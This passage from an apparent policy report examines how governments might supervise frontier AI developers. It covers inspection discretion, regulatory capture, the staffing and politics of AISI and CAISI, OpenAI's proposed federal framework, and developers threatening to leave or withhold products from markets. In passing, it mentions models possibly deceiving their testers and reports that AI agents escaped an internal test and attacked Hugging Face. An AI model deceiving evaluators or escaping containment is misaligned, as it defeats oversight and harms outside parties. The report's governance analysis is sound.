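All of these systems rely on officials to decide where to look. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that tested whether this discretion is worth having. The researchers worked with the Gujarat pollution board from the audit study to roughly double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of 960 plants. Officials normally chose which plants to visit, but the researchers assigned the extra visits at random.

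The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. When officials used their own judgement, they inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment's results, so it is less certain than a direct comparison.

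The officials' advantage over a random draw was their local knowledge, which gave them a fair idea of which plants were the worst. This is good evidence for discretion, and it comes from an agency with limited resources and an imperfect record. But a new regulator of frontier AI would not have such knowledge. Until its staff had spent time inside several developers, their guesses about where to look might be little better than chance.

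Random checks served a different purpose in the earlier audit experiment, where they worked well because they made it risky for auditors to invent readings. An AI supervisor could use both methods, for example by letting its staff choose four out of five inspections and drawing the fifth by lot. If the random inspections kept finding faults as serious as those found in the chosen ones, the supervisor would know that its staff's judgement was poor.

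### What carries over to frontier AI

The strongest argument for supervising frontier AI is the **small number of firms**. According to the LessWrong essay, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014, and only three to six American companies work at the AI frontier. Teams of that size for the six signatories of the White House Accord would need 90 to 120 people. AISI already has about that many technical staff, so a government that wants such teams could build them. Fees from developers could fund the teams, as fees from banks commonly fund supervision in finance.

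The number of frontier developers may not stay small. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that if more than a handful of companies gain leading capabilities, AISI might not have enough expertise to evaluate them all and would have to grow considerably. Supervisors might then have to keep dedicated teams only for the largest developers and supervise the others less closely.

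**Known failure modes** carry over to AI only in part. Banks and nuclear plants have widely accepted measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, but AI has no equivalent for model safety. The LessWrong essay argues that this makes flexible supervision more attractive than fixed rules. It does, but the lack of a measure also makes supervision harder to do well. SVB's supervisors missed a danger that textbooks already described, and AI supervisors would often have to look for dangers that textbooks don't cover.

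Some ways a developer can fail are familiar, however. Security engineers know how thieves steal files, how test environments leak and how gaps appear in logs. A new supervisor could start with these problems, which its staff could judge with confidence from the first day. It could take on harder questions, such as whether a model is deceiving its testers, as the science improves.

**Accident data** are much scarcer for AI. Hirtle and colleagues could compare many banks over many years, and the FAA could estimate future crashes from records of how aircraft and pilots behave. AI developers have had few serious incidents, and regulators do not hear about all of them. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether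 it told the AI Office about the breach of Australia's health portal. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the AI Act requires companies to report. A supervisor with access to internal logs could record near misses without waiting for the reporting requirements to be clarified, which may be one of its most useful tasks in its early years.

Frontier AI lacks the **slow product cycles** of aviation. Boeing announced the 737 MAX in 2011 and the FAA certified it in 2017. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, in September. An AI regulator that prepared an enforcement action as slowly as supervisors did against SVB would still be preparing it when the developer replaced the model in question.

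After hundreds of savings institutions failed in the 1980s, Congress tried to stop bank supervisors from acting too slowly by requiring them to take certain steps whenever a bank's capital fell below set levels. This did not help with SVB, because its reported capital looked healthy. For an AI developer, the trigger could instead be the supervisor's own unresolved findings. For example, a developer that had not repaired a leaking test environment within 30 days would have to stop running hacking tests there until it fixed the leak. Supervisors would still judge what counts as a fault, but they could no longer take months to decide what to do about it.

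## How can an agency draw on industry's expertise without being captured?

Most of the people able to judge a frontier model work for a developer, used to work for one, or might join one next year. A regulator will struggle to understand the models without these people, but if it depends on them, it risks regulatory capture, in which it serves the industry's interests instead of the public's. The US government depended on industry's experts in this way when Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX on its behalf.

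### How industries gain control of regulators

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually want regulation and that it mostly benefits them. A government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out competitors. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated American airlines since 1938 and had not let any new company start a major long-distance service.

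He attributed this to unequal stakes. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to each of five developers and costs 250 million adults $4 each. The public loses $1 billion, twice what the developers gain. But each developer will pay for lobbyists to protect its $100 million, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon studying a technical rule to save $4.

Stigler's theory is better at explaining why companies lobby than at predicting when they will succeed. For example, in 1978 Congress opened airline routes to competition although most of the large airlines objected. The theory also treats an industry as having one interest, but frontier developers often disagree about regulation.

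Companies can also gain control through what officials know. In 1991 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled an agency that investigates a firm for a legislature. The agency may find something that would cost the firm money, and the firm can offer favours, such as a future job, if the agency keeps quiet. In a simplified version, an honest report requires

official's reward for reporting ≥ k × G

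where G is what the firm gains from silence and k is the share of that gain that it can pass on to the official. If a finding would delay a launch at a cost of $200 million, and the developer can pass on 1% of this through a well-paid job, silence is worth $2 million to the official. No government will pay a bonus of that size for each honest report. It can reduce k by restricting which jobs officials take afterwards, or make silence harder by having several people see every result.

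Officials can also come to share industry's view without being offered favours. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 American rules on toxic air pollution in a 2011 study. Before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals, industry had more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with the agency as public-interest groups had. Coglianese and colleagues rate informal contact above other methods of getting information from companies, so an agency could follow their advice in good faith and still hear almost entirely from industry.

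### Close ties and a separate purpose

In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans argued that close ties to industry can make a state body stronger. He compared how South Korea, Brazil and India tried to build computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s, and concluded that the most effective agencies were both *embedded* and *autonomous*. Their officials had regular channels for negotiating with companies and learning from them, but the agencies stayed autonomous by recruiting on merit, offering long careers and giving staff a shared purpose that did not come from the companies.

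Autonomy and ties to industry are each much less useful without the other. Autonomous officials who lack ties do not know what companies can do, so their plans fail when factories try to carry them out. Officials who have ties but lack autonomy end up serving the companies' interests.

Evans studied governments that wanted an industry to grow, so officials and companies had broadly the same aim. A safety regulator sometimes has to stop a company from doing something profitable, which puts more strain on the regulator's autonomy. Evans also noticed that success could weaken the arrangement, because Korean companies needed the state less as they grew rich. Frontier developers were already rich when governments began building agencies to deal with them.

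### Letting outsiders watch the relationship

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate also help the company capture the regulator. When the same people deal with each other for years, they learn to trust each other and settle problems quickly, but they may also learn to overlook them. Moving officials to new posts every year would disrupt cooperation as well as capture.

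Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the relationship and add a third party to it. They would give a public-interest group:

- all the information the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when the regulator negotiates with the company;
- the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

An outside group with a seat in the regulatory process would know if officials let a company off too lightly, and could sue. Companies might capture that group as well, so other groups should be able to compete for its seat.

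AI developers might be less candid if an outside group sat in on every conversation, and some evidence, such as test results on biological weapons, is too dangerous to share widely. A government could still admit a few people with security clearance and give other groups the reasons for a decision without the hazardous details. The White House, by contrast, showed its draft testing framework to developers but has not published it.

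Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, recalled that the mission of CAISI's predecessor included working with academics and civil society as well as companies. Even then, a proposed working group on society and technology became one on safety and security. When the Commerce Department renamed the unit CAISI in June 2025, it called the unit "industry's primary point of contact". The department also wanted CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and an agency that represents companies' interests abroad can hardly judge those companies neutrally.

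### How AI companies influence policy

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They asked what capture would look like, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how.

| Channel of influence | Experts who mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
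| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts mainly feared that there would be no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. The airline board, by contrast, had strict rules that protected existing companies. Both problems could arise in AI, and a critic who looks only for weak rules may miss strict ones that only the largest developers can afford to meet.

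These counts measure how many experts thought of each channel, not how often it changed a policy. The seventeen experts also work in the same field and may have read the same articles, so their answers may not be independent. But agenda-setting is plausibly powerful because it happens before there is a formal decision for opponents to appeal.

There are much better data, mostly from finance, on officials who leave for industry, and these do not support the simplest version of the worry. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators from their published CVs and found that more left for industry when enforcement was intense. If officials earned jobs by going easy on banks, one would expect the opposite. The researchers thought banks were hiring people who understood complicated rules. This creates a different temptation, because officials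 who expect to sell that knowledge have a reason to keep the rules complicated.

Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. Those who later took private jobs had generally enforced the law at least as aggressively as the others, perhaps to show how good they were. But lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

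A study of credit ratings is less reassuring. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found that before analysts left to work for a company they had been rating, they rated it more favourably than other agencies did.

These findings are compatible. An official who wants a job somewhere in a large industry benefits from a reputation for being tough and competent, but one who wants a job at a particular company benefits from pleasing it. Frontier AI is closer to the second case because it has so few employers. An official who tests models and plans to leave government will often be testing the work of a likely future employer.

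A long ban on joining any developer would deal with this, but it would also put off many of the best applicants because it would rule out most of the jobs in their field. A narrower rule could keep staff off cases involving a company they recently left or are talking to about a job. A large agency can apply such a rule more easily. If three of a hundred testers have to step aside, the other 97 can cover for them, but a team of five might have nobody left who understands the subject.

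### Staff, money and computing

The public bodies that deal with frontier developers have very different resources.

| Body | Resources in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff; £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026; priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion |
| CAISI (US) | $10 million a year; an acting director |
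| AI Office (EU) | About 140 staff, of whom about 40 work on AI safety |
| DIGIT (New York) | First full-time hire in September 2026; large developers pay its running costs |
| Binghamton research centre (New York) | $55 million in donations and capital |

AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), planned to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to maintain its current work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then announced another £120 million but gave no period for spending it. If AISI spent the extra money evenly over those four years, it would have £90 million a year, 50% more than planned.

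The AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, but it shares them with other researchers. It needs far less computing than a developer because testing a model takes far less than training one. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) expects the main costs of an American testing body to be specialist staff and secure computing for classified work. She notes that a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current funding.

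New York has split the work among DIGIT, the Binghamton centre and the attorney general's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for her office's other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring. Her office has also encouraged employees of AI companies to come forward as whistleblowers. Sharing scarce experts among three bodies may leave each of them short, but a developer would have to win over all three.

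Some public bodies also rely on companies for resources. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than that, because the companies set the prices used to value them. The government has to decide whether to regulate these companies, and its new lab would be harder to run if they withdrew the credits. This is not capture in the ordinary sense, because the lab itself will not regulate anyone.

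Industry also lobbies for better-funded testers. Britain's technology trade association, techUK, had asked for more money for AISI, and its *Budget Bytes* called the increase "a welcome win". But AISI is not a regulator, and the industry's support might not last if it became one.

### How AISI hired its staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a government can attract people who could work for a developer. In 2024 it reported that it had just over 30 technical researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco to recruit more. By June 2026 it had more than 100. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and other senior scientists at the institute had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

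Pay helped the AI Security Institute (AISI) recruit. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer* offers between £65,000 and £145,000 in most cases, outside the usual government pay scale for digital staff. AISI adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, nearly half of the total. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. These salaries are high for government, but a developer can offer much more.

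AISI also changed how it selects people. Candidates for technical jobs take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. AISI says it can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas, while its other staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules.

Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that hiring practices meant to be fair, such as anonymous applications and identical panel interviews, can make rare technical skills harder to spot. AISI tried "Class Approvals", which let it hire more quickly while keeping the usual standards for interviews and oversight.

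Security clearance rules are harder to change. The common levels usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten years. AISI could therefore hire a researcher from California within months but be unable to show her the intelligence that would make her work more useful.

AISI is clearly embedded in Evans's sense. It also recruits on merit and advertises its public purpose as a reason to join. It is less clear whether AISI offers the long careers that Evans thought made officials loyal to their agency. Wallich says rigid promotion rules frustrate public employees, and AISI's careers page already lists a former chief scientist and a former research director. People who come for three years can do excellent work, but they will have their next job in mind for much of that time.

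### What happened to CAISI

CAISI's troubles in 2026 came mostly from the White House. In April the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the unit's director, and within days asked him to resign. The White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report relayed in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration, and some officials thought the dispute was why Burns was asked to leave, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

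The government could have guarded against capture without removing Burns as director of CAISI, by keeping him away from decisions about Anthropic, his former employer, and letting him run the rest. AISI employs former employees of several developers in senior posts. If the dispute with Anthropic was the reason for the removal, other researchers learned that a job at CAISI could depend on whether the president was on good terms with their former employer.

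His successor, Chris Fall, had held senior posts in the Energy Department and had no such ties. He resigned after three months, and the administration did not explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent institute, NIST, became acting director. Earlier that month, the White House had left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, although CAISI assesses cybersecurity risks.

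Officials had also limited what the unit could publish. In May, White House officials told it to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the president's new executive order, Hindustan Times reported. CAISI kept testing models privately. In August, Congress asked why the reports had stopped.

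Cairncross had gained a formal say over the unit by then. Around April, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited him and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage CAISI, according to an official cited by CNA. The three officials whom the White House planned to move in October were to report to the same two men because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that officials at the unit had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who did not want to be named.

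There is a reasonable case for some of this. The National Security Agency knows more about hacking than CAISI, and some findings are better kept secret. A president is also entitled to direct an executive agency, and voters can hold him responsible for the results. But security does not explain why CAISI had to remove an announcement that only named the companies it was working with.

### Capture by companies and control by politicians

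An agency is captured by industry when companies can get it to put their interests first. It is under political control when elected leaders or their appointees decide what it does. Some political control is legitimate and necessary, but it damages the agency's work when officials change or suppress technical findings they consider inconvenient.

The two can be hard to tell apart from outside because both may lead to an unpublished report. CAISI's silence protects any developer whose model did badly, and critics told the Associated Press that the unit might soften its findings to please the industry. But OpenAI had talked to administration officials about the importance of preserving CAISI's power, so at least one large developer seems to have wanted a stronger unit. The better-documented explanation for the silence is a struggle within the government, in which security officials wanted more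 control over testing and others thought those officials were duplicating CAISI's work.

Companies can also gain influence through politicians. If a minister can overrule an agency, a developer only has to persuade the minister, even if the agency's staff are incorruptible.

An agency that cuts its ties with companies loses allies who might defend its budget, and then depends more on the politicians of the day. But if it relies on companies to defend it, it owes them something. Fees set by law, as in New York, partly protect a regulator from both companies and politicians, since neither a developer nor a new governor can simply stop the money. Publishing test results by default also helps, because a minister or company that wants a result kept secret has to ask and give a reason.

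### OpenAI's plan for its own regulation

On 2 June 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI offered Congress a complete design for federal regulation of companies like itself. The proposal would make CAISI permanent by law and give it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computing. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by it before release.

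Much of the plan would strengthen the government. Large developers would need an independent audit every year, as they will in Illinois. CAISI would certify outside assessors, who would regularly examine how companies use their most capable models internally and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Employees could report serious concerns to a regulator without retaliation. The plan also rejects blanket protection from lawsuits, although OpenAI would presumably benefit from such protection.

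Other parts serve the company better than the public. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release. If the agency missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose CAISI has one team, an evaluation takes 30 days and the deadline is 45 days. Three developers submit models on the same day. The team finishes the first evaluation on day 30 and is halfway through the second on day 45, when the second and third developers may both go ahead. This could happen without coordination, since developers often launch models within days of each other.

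Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline. Because the extension would be limited, a slow agency could not hold up a model indefinitely, which is OpenAI's legitimate concern. A developer would also no longer gain by submitting its model at a busy time.

The plan would also have Congress override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI says this should happen with the full federal framework "in place", so it is not openly asking for a period with no rules. But Khan warns that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, while CAISI may need years to develop its tests and certify assessors. If Congress overrode state laws first, California's existing duties could disappear before a working replacement existed.

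Incident reporting also has a gap. OpenAI's plan covers critical incidents "involving deployed models". The agents that attacked Hugging Face the following month had escaped from an internal test, so OpenAI might have argued that it had no duty to report the attack.

Khan is most concerned about who writes the tests. CAISI would formally write them, but it would develop its methods with the developers and use measurements they supply. The law might look neutral while the companies largely decided what counted as dangerous. CAISI needs their help because they have most of the expertise. She recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them, and keep the final decision on what they contain. The plan would also bring in experts from industry temporarily, but it has no specific rules on conflicts of interest or on how soon they could return to industry.

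She also questions the need for a new market of private assessors. Private assessors are useful when a government has too many companies to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could do the work, perhaps sooner, and developers would not be paying them. A private market would make more sense if the number of models and internal uses grew quickly.

Not all developers want the same regulator. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Under Stigler's theory, this proposal may also be self-interested, because strict testing may suit a company that already spends heavily on safety. Legislators can still learn more from two conflicting proposals than from either alone by asking each company what is wrong with the other's.

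Agencies still need their own staff who can follow industry's answers. Khan argues that policymakers who merely ratify a company's proposal would fail to meet the plan's own principle that democratic governments should set the rules.

Congress could also use OpenAI's wish for a single national law to strengthen CAISI. It could keep the state laws in force until CAISI had, for example, evaluated every new frontier model on time for a year. OpenAI would then have a strong reason to keep lobbying for CAISI's budget.

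## How much does a firm's ability to move or withhold products weaken a regulator?

Developers can argue with a regulator about its rules, as OpenAI did in its plan for federal regulation, or they can try to get out of its reach. There are five main kinds of exit.

| What the firm does | What it costs the firm | What the regulator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Moves its headquarters | Legal fees, taxes, and staff who refuse to follow | Powers over the firm as a local company or charity |
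| Trains models or builds data centres elsewhere | Billions of dollars, and years of waiting for electricity and chips | Physical inspection, and rules that cover only local development |
| Moves staff | Disruption and resignations | Easy access to interviews, and often whistleblower protection |
| Withholds a product | Revenue, and customers who may go to a competitor | Most powers that depend on a local sale |
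| Releases model weights | Income from exclusive access, and control over how people use the model | Any real power to recall the model |

Moving headquarters achieves little against laws that cover products. The EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act both apply to developers based elsewhere.

Developers also can't easily move data centres they have already built, so a threat to move training is usually a threat to build the next data centre elsewhere. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that the largest training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Few places can supply that much, which limits where a developer could credibly threaten to go.

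Releasing weights is the only one of the five that the firm can't reverse. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. A regulator could still fine the developer, but could no longer stop people from using the model.

### How a threat works before anyone leaves

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied what people do when a company or organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work.

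Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave, even if nobody mentions leaving. But when leaving is very easy, people may not bother to complain. He had seen this in Nigeria, where the customers who cared most about good service sent their goods by lorry instead of rail, so the railways lost the critics who might have made them improve.

Officials may likewise soften a draft rule because they know that a developer could withhold its next model, even if the developer has made no threat. If the developer leaves, officials also lose a source of information, because it has less reason to explain its costs and safeguards to them.

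A firm gains by leaving a market if

cost of complying > profit lost by leaving + cost of moving

Suppose a rule would cost a developer $60 million a year. A threat to leave the market is credible if the developer earns only $40 million a year in profit there and can withdraw at little cost, but not if it earns $400 million. The same rule may therefore be safe to adopt in a large market and risky in a small one.

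Officials seldom know these figures, so a developer can bluff. Suppose they think the developer has a 20% chance of leaving and that its departure would cost the country $1 billion in jobs, taxes and access to AI. The expected loss is $200 million. If weakening the rule would cost the public only $150 million, officials will weaken it, even though they think the developer would probably have stayed.

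### Lowering standards or exporting them

Governments that compete for companies may keep lowering their standards to attract them. The political scientist David Vogel called this the Delaware effect, after the state where many large American companies are registered.

In *Trading Up* (1995), Vogel described an opposite pattern, which he called the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. To keep selling there, carmakers built cars that met the limits, and in 1990 Congress raised national standards to about California's level. By then the carmakers had less reason to object because they already knew how to comply.

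The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the EU in a 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*. Companies that change a product to satisfy European rules sometimes sell the same version everywhere, because this is cheaper than making two. She listed five conditions for this: a large market, strict rules, the capacity to enforce them, targets of regulation that cannot easily move away, and products that are costly to split into separate versions.

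Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these conditions to AI two years before the EU adopted its AI Act. They tentatively expected parts of the act to change products outside Europe, possibly including foundation models, although the draft they studied did not yet have specific rules for foundation models.

The EU has a large market of about 450 million people, and the leading American developers sell there. But a developer short of computing power could leave Europe and use the freed capacity to serve customers elsewhere, so it would lose less than the full value of its European sales.

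The AI Office's **enforcement capacity** is less certain because it has a small safety staff and has publicly gone no further than written questions. But the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a developer that threatens to leave for a few months may have to consider that the Commission could keep it out for longer.

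The EU's rules are the strictest in most respects, although Illinois will require annual audits and the AI Act does not. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws, and so unlikely to export its standards. They were right about federal legislation, but the United States had a worldwide effect without it when its export control order against Fable 5 took the model away from users everywhere.

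Bradford's condition that targets cannot move holds for European consumers, who are unlikely to emigrate for a better AI product. A rule on sales in Europe therefore applies to any company that sells to them, whereas a rule on training in Europe would apply only to companies that chose to train there. Siegmann and Anderljung add that demand must not fall much when compliance makes a product more expensive or worse. If customers stopped using the compliant version, the market would shrink and the developer would have less reason to stay.

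Whether frontier AI is **costly to divide** by market depends on the rule. A developer that has to test a model for biological risks before selling it in Europe has little reason to train a second, untested model for everyone else. Siegmann and Anderljung call this split "early forking". The versions diverge early in development, and the company must then maintain both. But a developer can cheaply block European users from a finished product or launch it there later. European rules on training, testing and security are therefore more likely to spread than rules on features that a company can switch off by country.

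There is little evidence that this has happened. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice prepare safety frameworks that generally cover a model wherever they sell it, but several had published such frameworks before the Code existed. American state laws have also become more alike, but not always by becoming stricter. New York's governor had her state's stricter bill amended to resemble California's.

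### Two examiners for the same bank

American banks can choose some of their regulators by operating under either a national licence, called a charter, or a state one, and they can switch without moving their headquarters. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a charter under the Office of Thrift Supervision. Its previous regulators had been looking more closely at its property appraisals and had concerns about one of its riskier types of mortgage.

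Banks choose their charters, and with them their regulators, so it is hard to tell whether a regulator is lenient or has safer banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoided this problem by studying state-chartered banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn. The law fixed the rotation, usually at 12 or 18 months, so a bank could not pick the examiner for its next inspection. Both sets of examiners applied the same rules and rated the bank from 1 (best) to 5.

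Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) found in the working version of their article that federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades from 1996 to 2010 and state examiners made 38%. The federal share rose to 69% for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners partly reversed this by making 55% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion.

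After federal inspections, banks also held more capital and admitted to more bad loans, and their profits fell. Lending growth showed no change, so the tougher examiners do not seem to have restricted credit, at least in the short run.

The leniency may have contributed to banks' later troubles. Banks with a one-standard-deviation larger gap between their past federal and state ratings were 40% more likely to get into severe difficulty later. Agarwal and colleagues caution that this does not prove leniency caused the trouble, but the result held up when they checked whether it was explained by complicated banks, which examiners might disagree about anyway.

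State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agencies were short of money and skilled staff. The researchers found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job.

This is better evidence about how a local economy influences regulators than about threats to leave, since the fixed rotation stopped banks from choosing their examiner each time. However, the researchers also found that banks' decisions about which states to enter or move to were related to how lenient those states' examiners were. California is in a similar position to those states because frontier developers employ many people there and pay a lot of tax, so an official might go easy on them without being threatened. But the banks in the study were mostly small and in good condition, while frontier developers are among the most valuable companies in the world.

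The study also bears on how state and federal bodies should divide AI oversight. Both examiners had inspected banks at the same time before the rotation began, and once they took turns, the banks received better ratings than similar banks whose supervision had not changed. If several governments oversee the same developer, they may do better to examine it together, so that the stricter one is always present.

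### Threats to leave Europe and California

In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The final act imposed duties on general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's original draft. OpenAI stayed and later signed the Code of Practice.

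OpenAI had also lobbied for lighter rules. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had urged officials not to treat general-purpose systems as automatically "high-risk", and the final act does not treat them that way. Lobbying may have gained the company more than Altman's remark did, although Hirschman would say that officials listened more carefully because they knew it could leave.

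Threats to leave California have been vaguer. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that the bill SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving. Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill. He gave other reasons, and there is no way to know how much OpenAI's warning influenced him.

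In 2025, California's attorney general was reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit business, which a charity controlled. In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had discussed leaving the state, and OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. In October, the attorney general allowed the restructuring and announced that OpenAI had promised to stay in California.

Moving headquarters could have mattered more here than under SB 1047, because the attorney general's authority came from OpenAI's charitable assets and its presence in the state. But the company needed his consent and could hardly have moved those assets without him noticing. He used this leverage to get a promise that made the company less likely to leave. A state that bargains for a company to stay, though, may have to give up something in return that the public can't easily see.

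### Products held back from Europe

Companies have withheld products from Europe more often than they have left it. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI had more to gain from returning than from holding out, and it restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

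Meta has held out for longer. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next image-capable models in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, barred people and companies based in the EU from using the image models. But Meta had put the weights online, so Europeans willing to break the licence could still use them.

Meta also refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. Meta still sells in Europe under the act and gave up only the lighter scrutiny promised to signatories, so its refusal was not an exit.

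These cases are striking but not typical. A study reported in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) found that companies had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language model releases in Europe compared with the United States, and attributed this to data protection rules. The report appeared a month before the Commission could enforce the AI Act against frontier developers, so it does not show how those developers will respond to the Act.

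The most prominent dispute in 2026 involved Apple, which is not a frontier developer and was objecting to a different law, the Digital Markets Act. The Act requires Apple to open parts of the iPhone to competing services, including other companies' AI assistants. In June, Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It said officials had rejected all its proposals, including a controlled way for other assistants to use the phone and an 18-month plan for introducing it (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

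Apple carried out the threat. It released Siri AI in September but withheld it from the EU and China, though not from Britain, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Mac users in the EU could still get it, according to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*.

Apple says giving other assistants such deep access would endanger users' privacy and security. The Commission replies that the law does not prevent a launch and that the decision is entirely Apple's. The journalist Mark Gurman thinks Apple is using the delay to pressure the Commission, hoping frustrated customers will turn against the EU's approach, according to SMARTmania's *Na Siri AI si uživatelé v Evropě počkají nekonečně dlouho*. Apple could have a real security concern and also be using the delay as pressure. Heute's *Apple-KI* reported that in October, Gurman's best case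 for a European launch was the end of March 2027.

Withholding one feature costs Apple much less than leaving the EU would, because Europeans can still buy iPhones, so a threat to withhold is more credible than a threat to leave. A developer could similarly sell its older models in Europe and keep back the newest. The Commission would keep its authority over the models on sale but might have little over the one it most wanted to examine.

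Public bodies can also have to wait for access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The delay need not have come from a dispute over European rules, since Anthropic restricted who could use the model and the US export controls in June also covered it. But for those three months, the agency could not use the model to look for weaknesses in European systems, while some companies could.

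### Manus moved, and China reversed the sale

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, went much further than any of these companies. Its founders started it in China. After the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested, they moved the headquarters to Singapore and closed the Chinese operations. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion.

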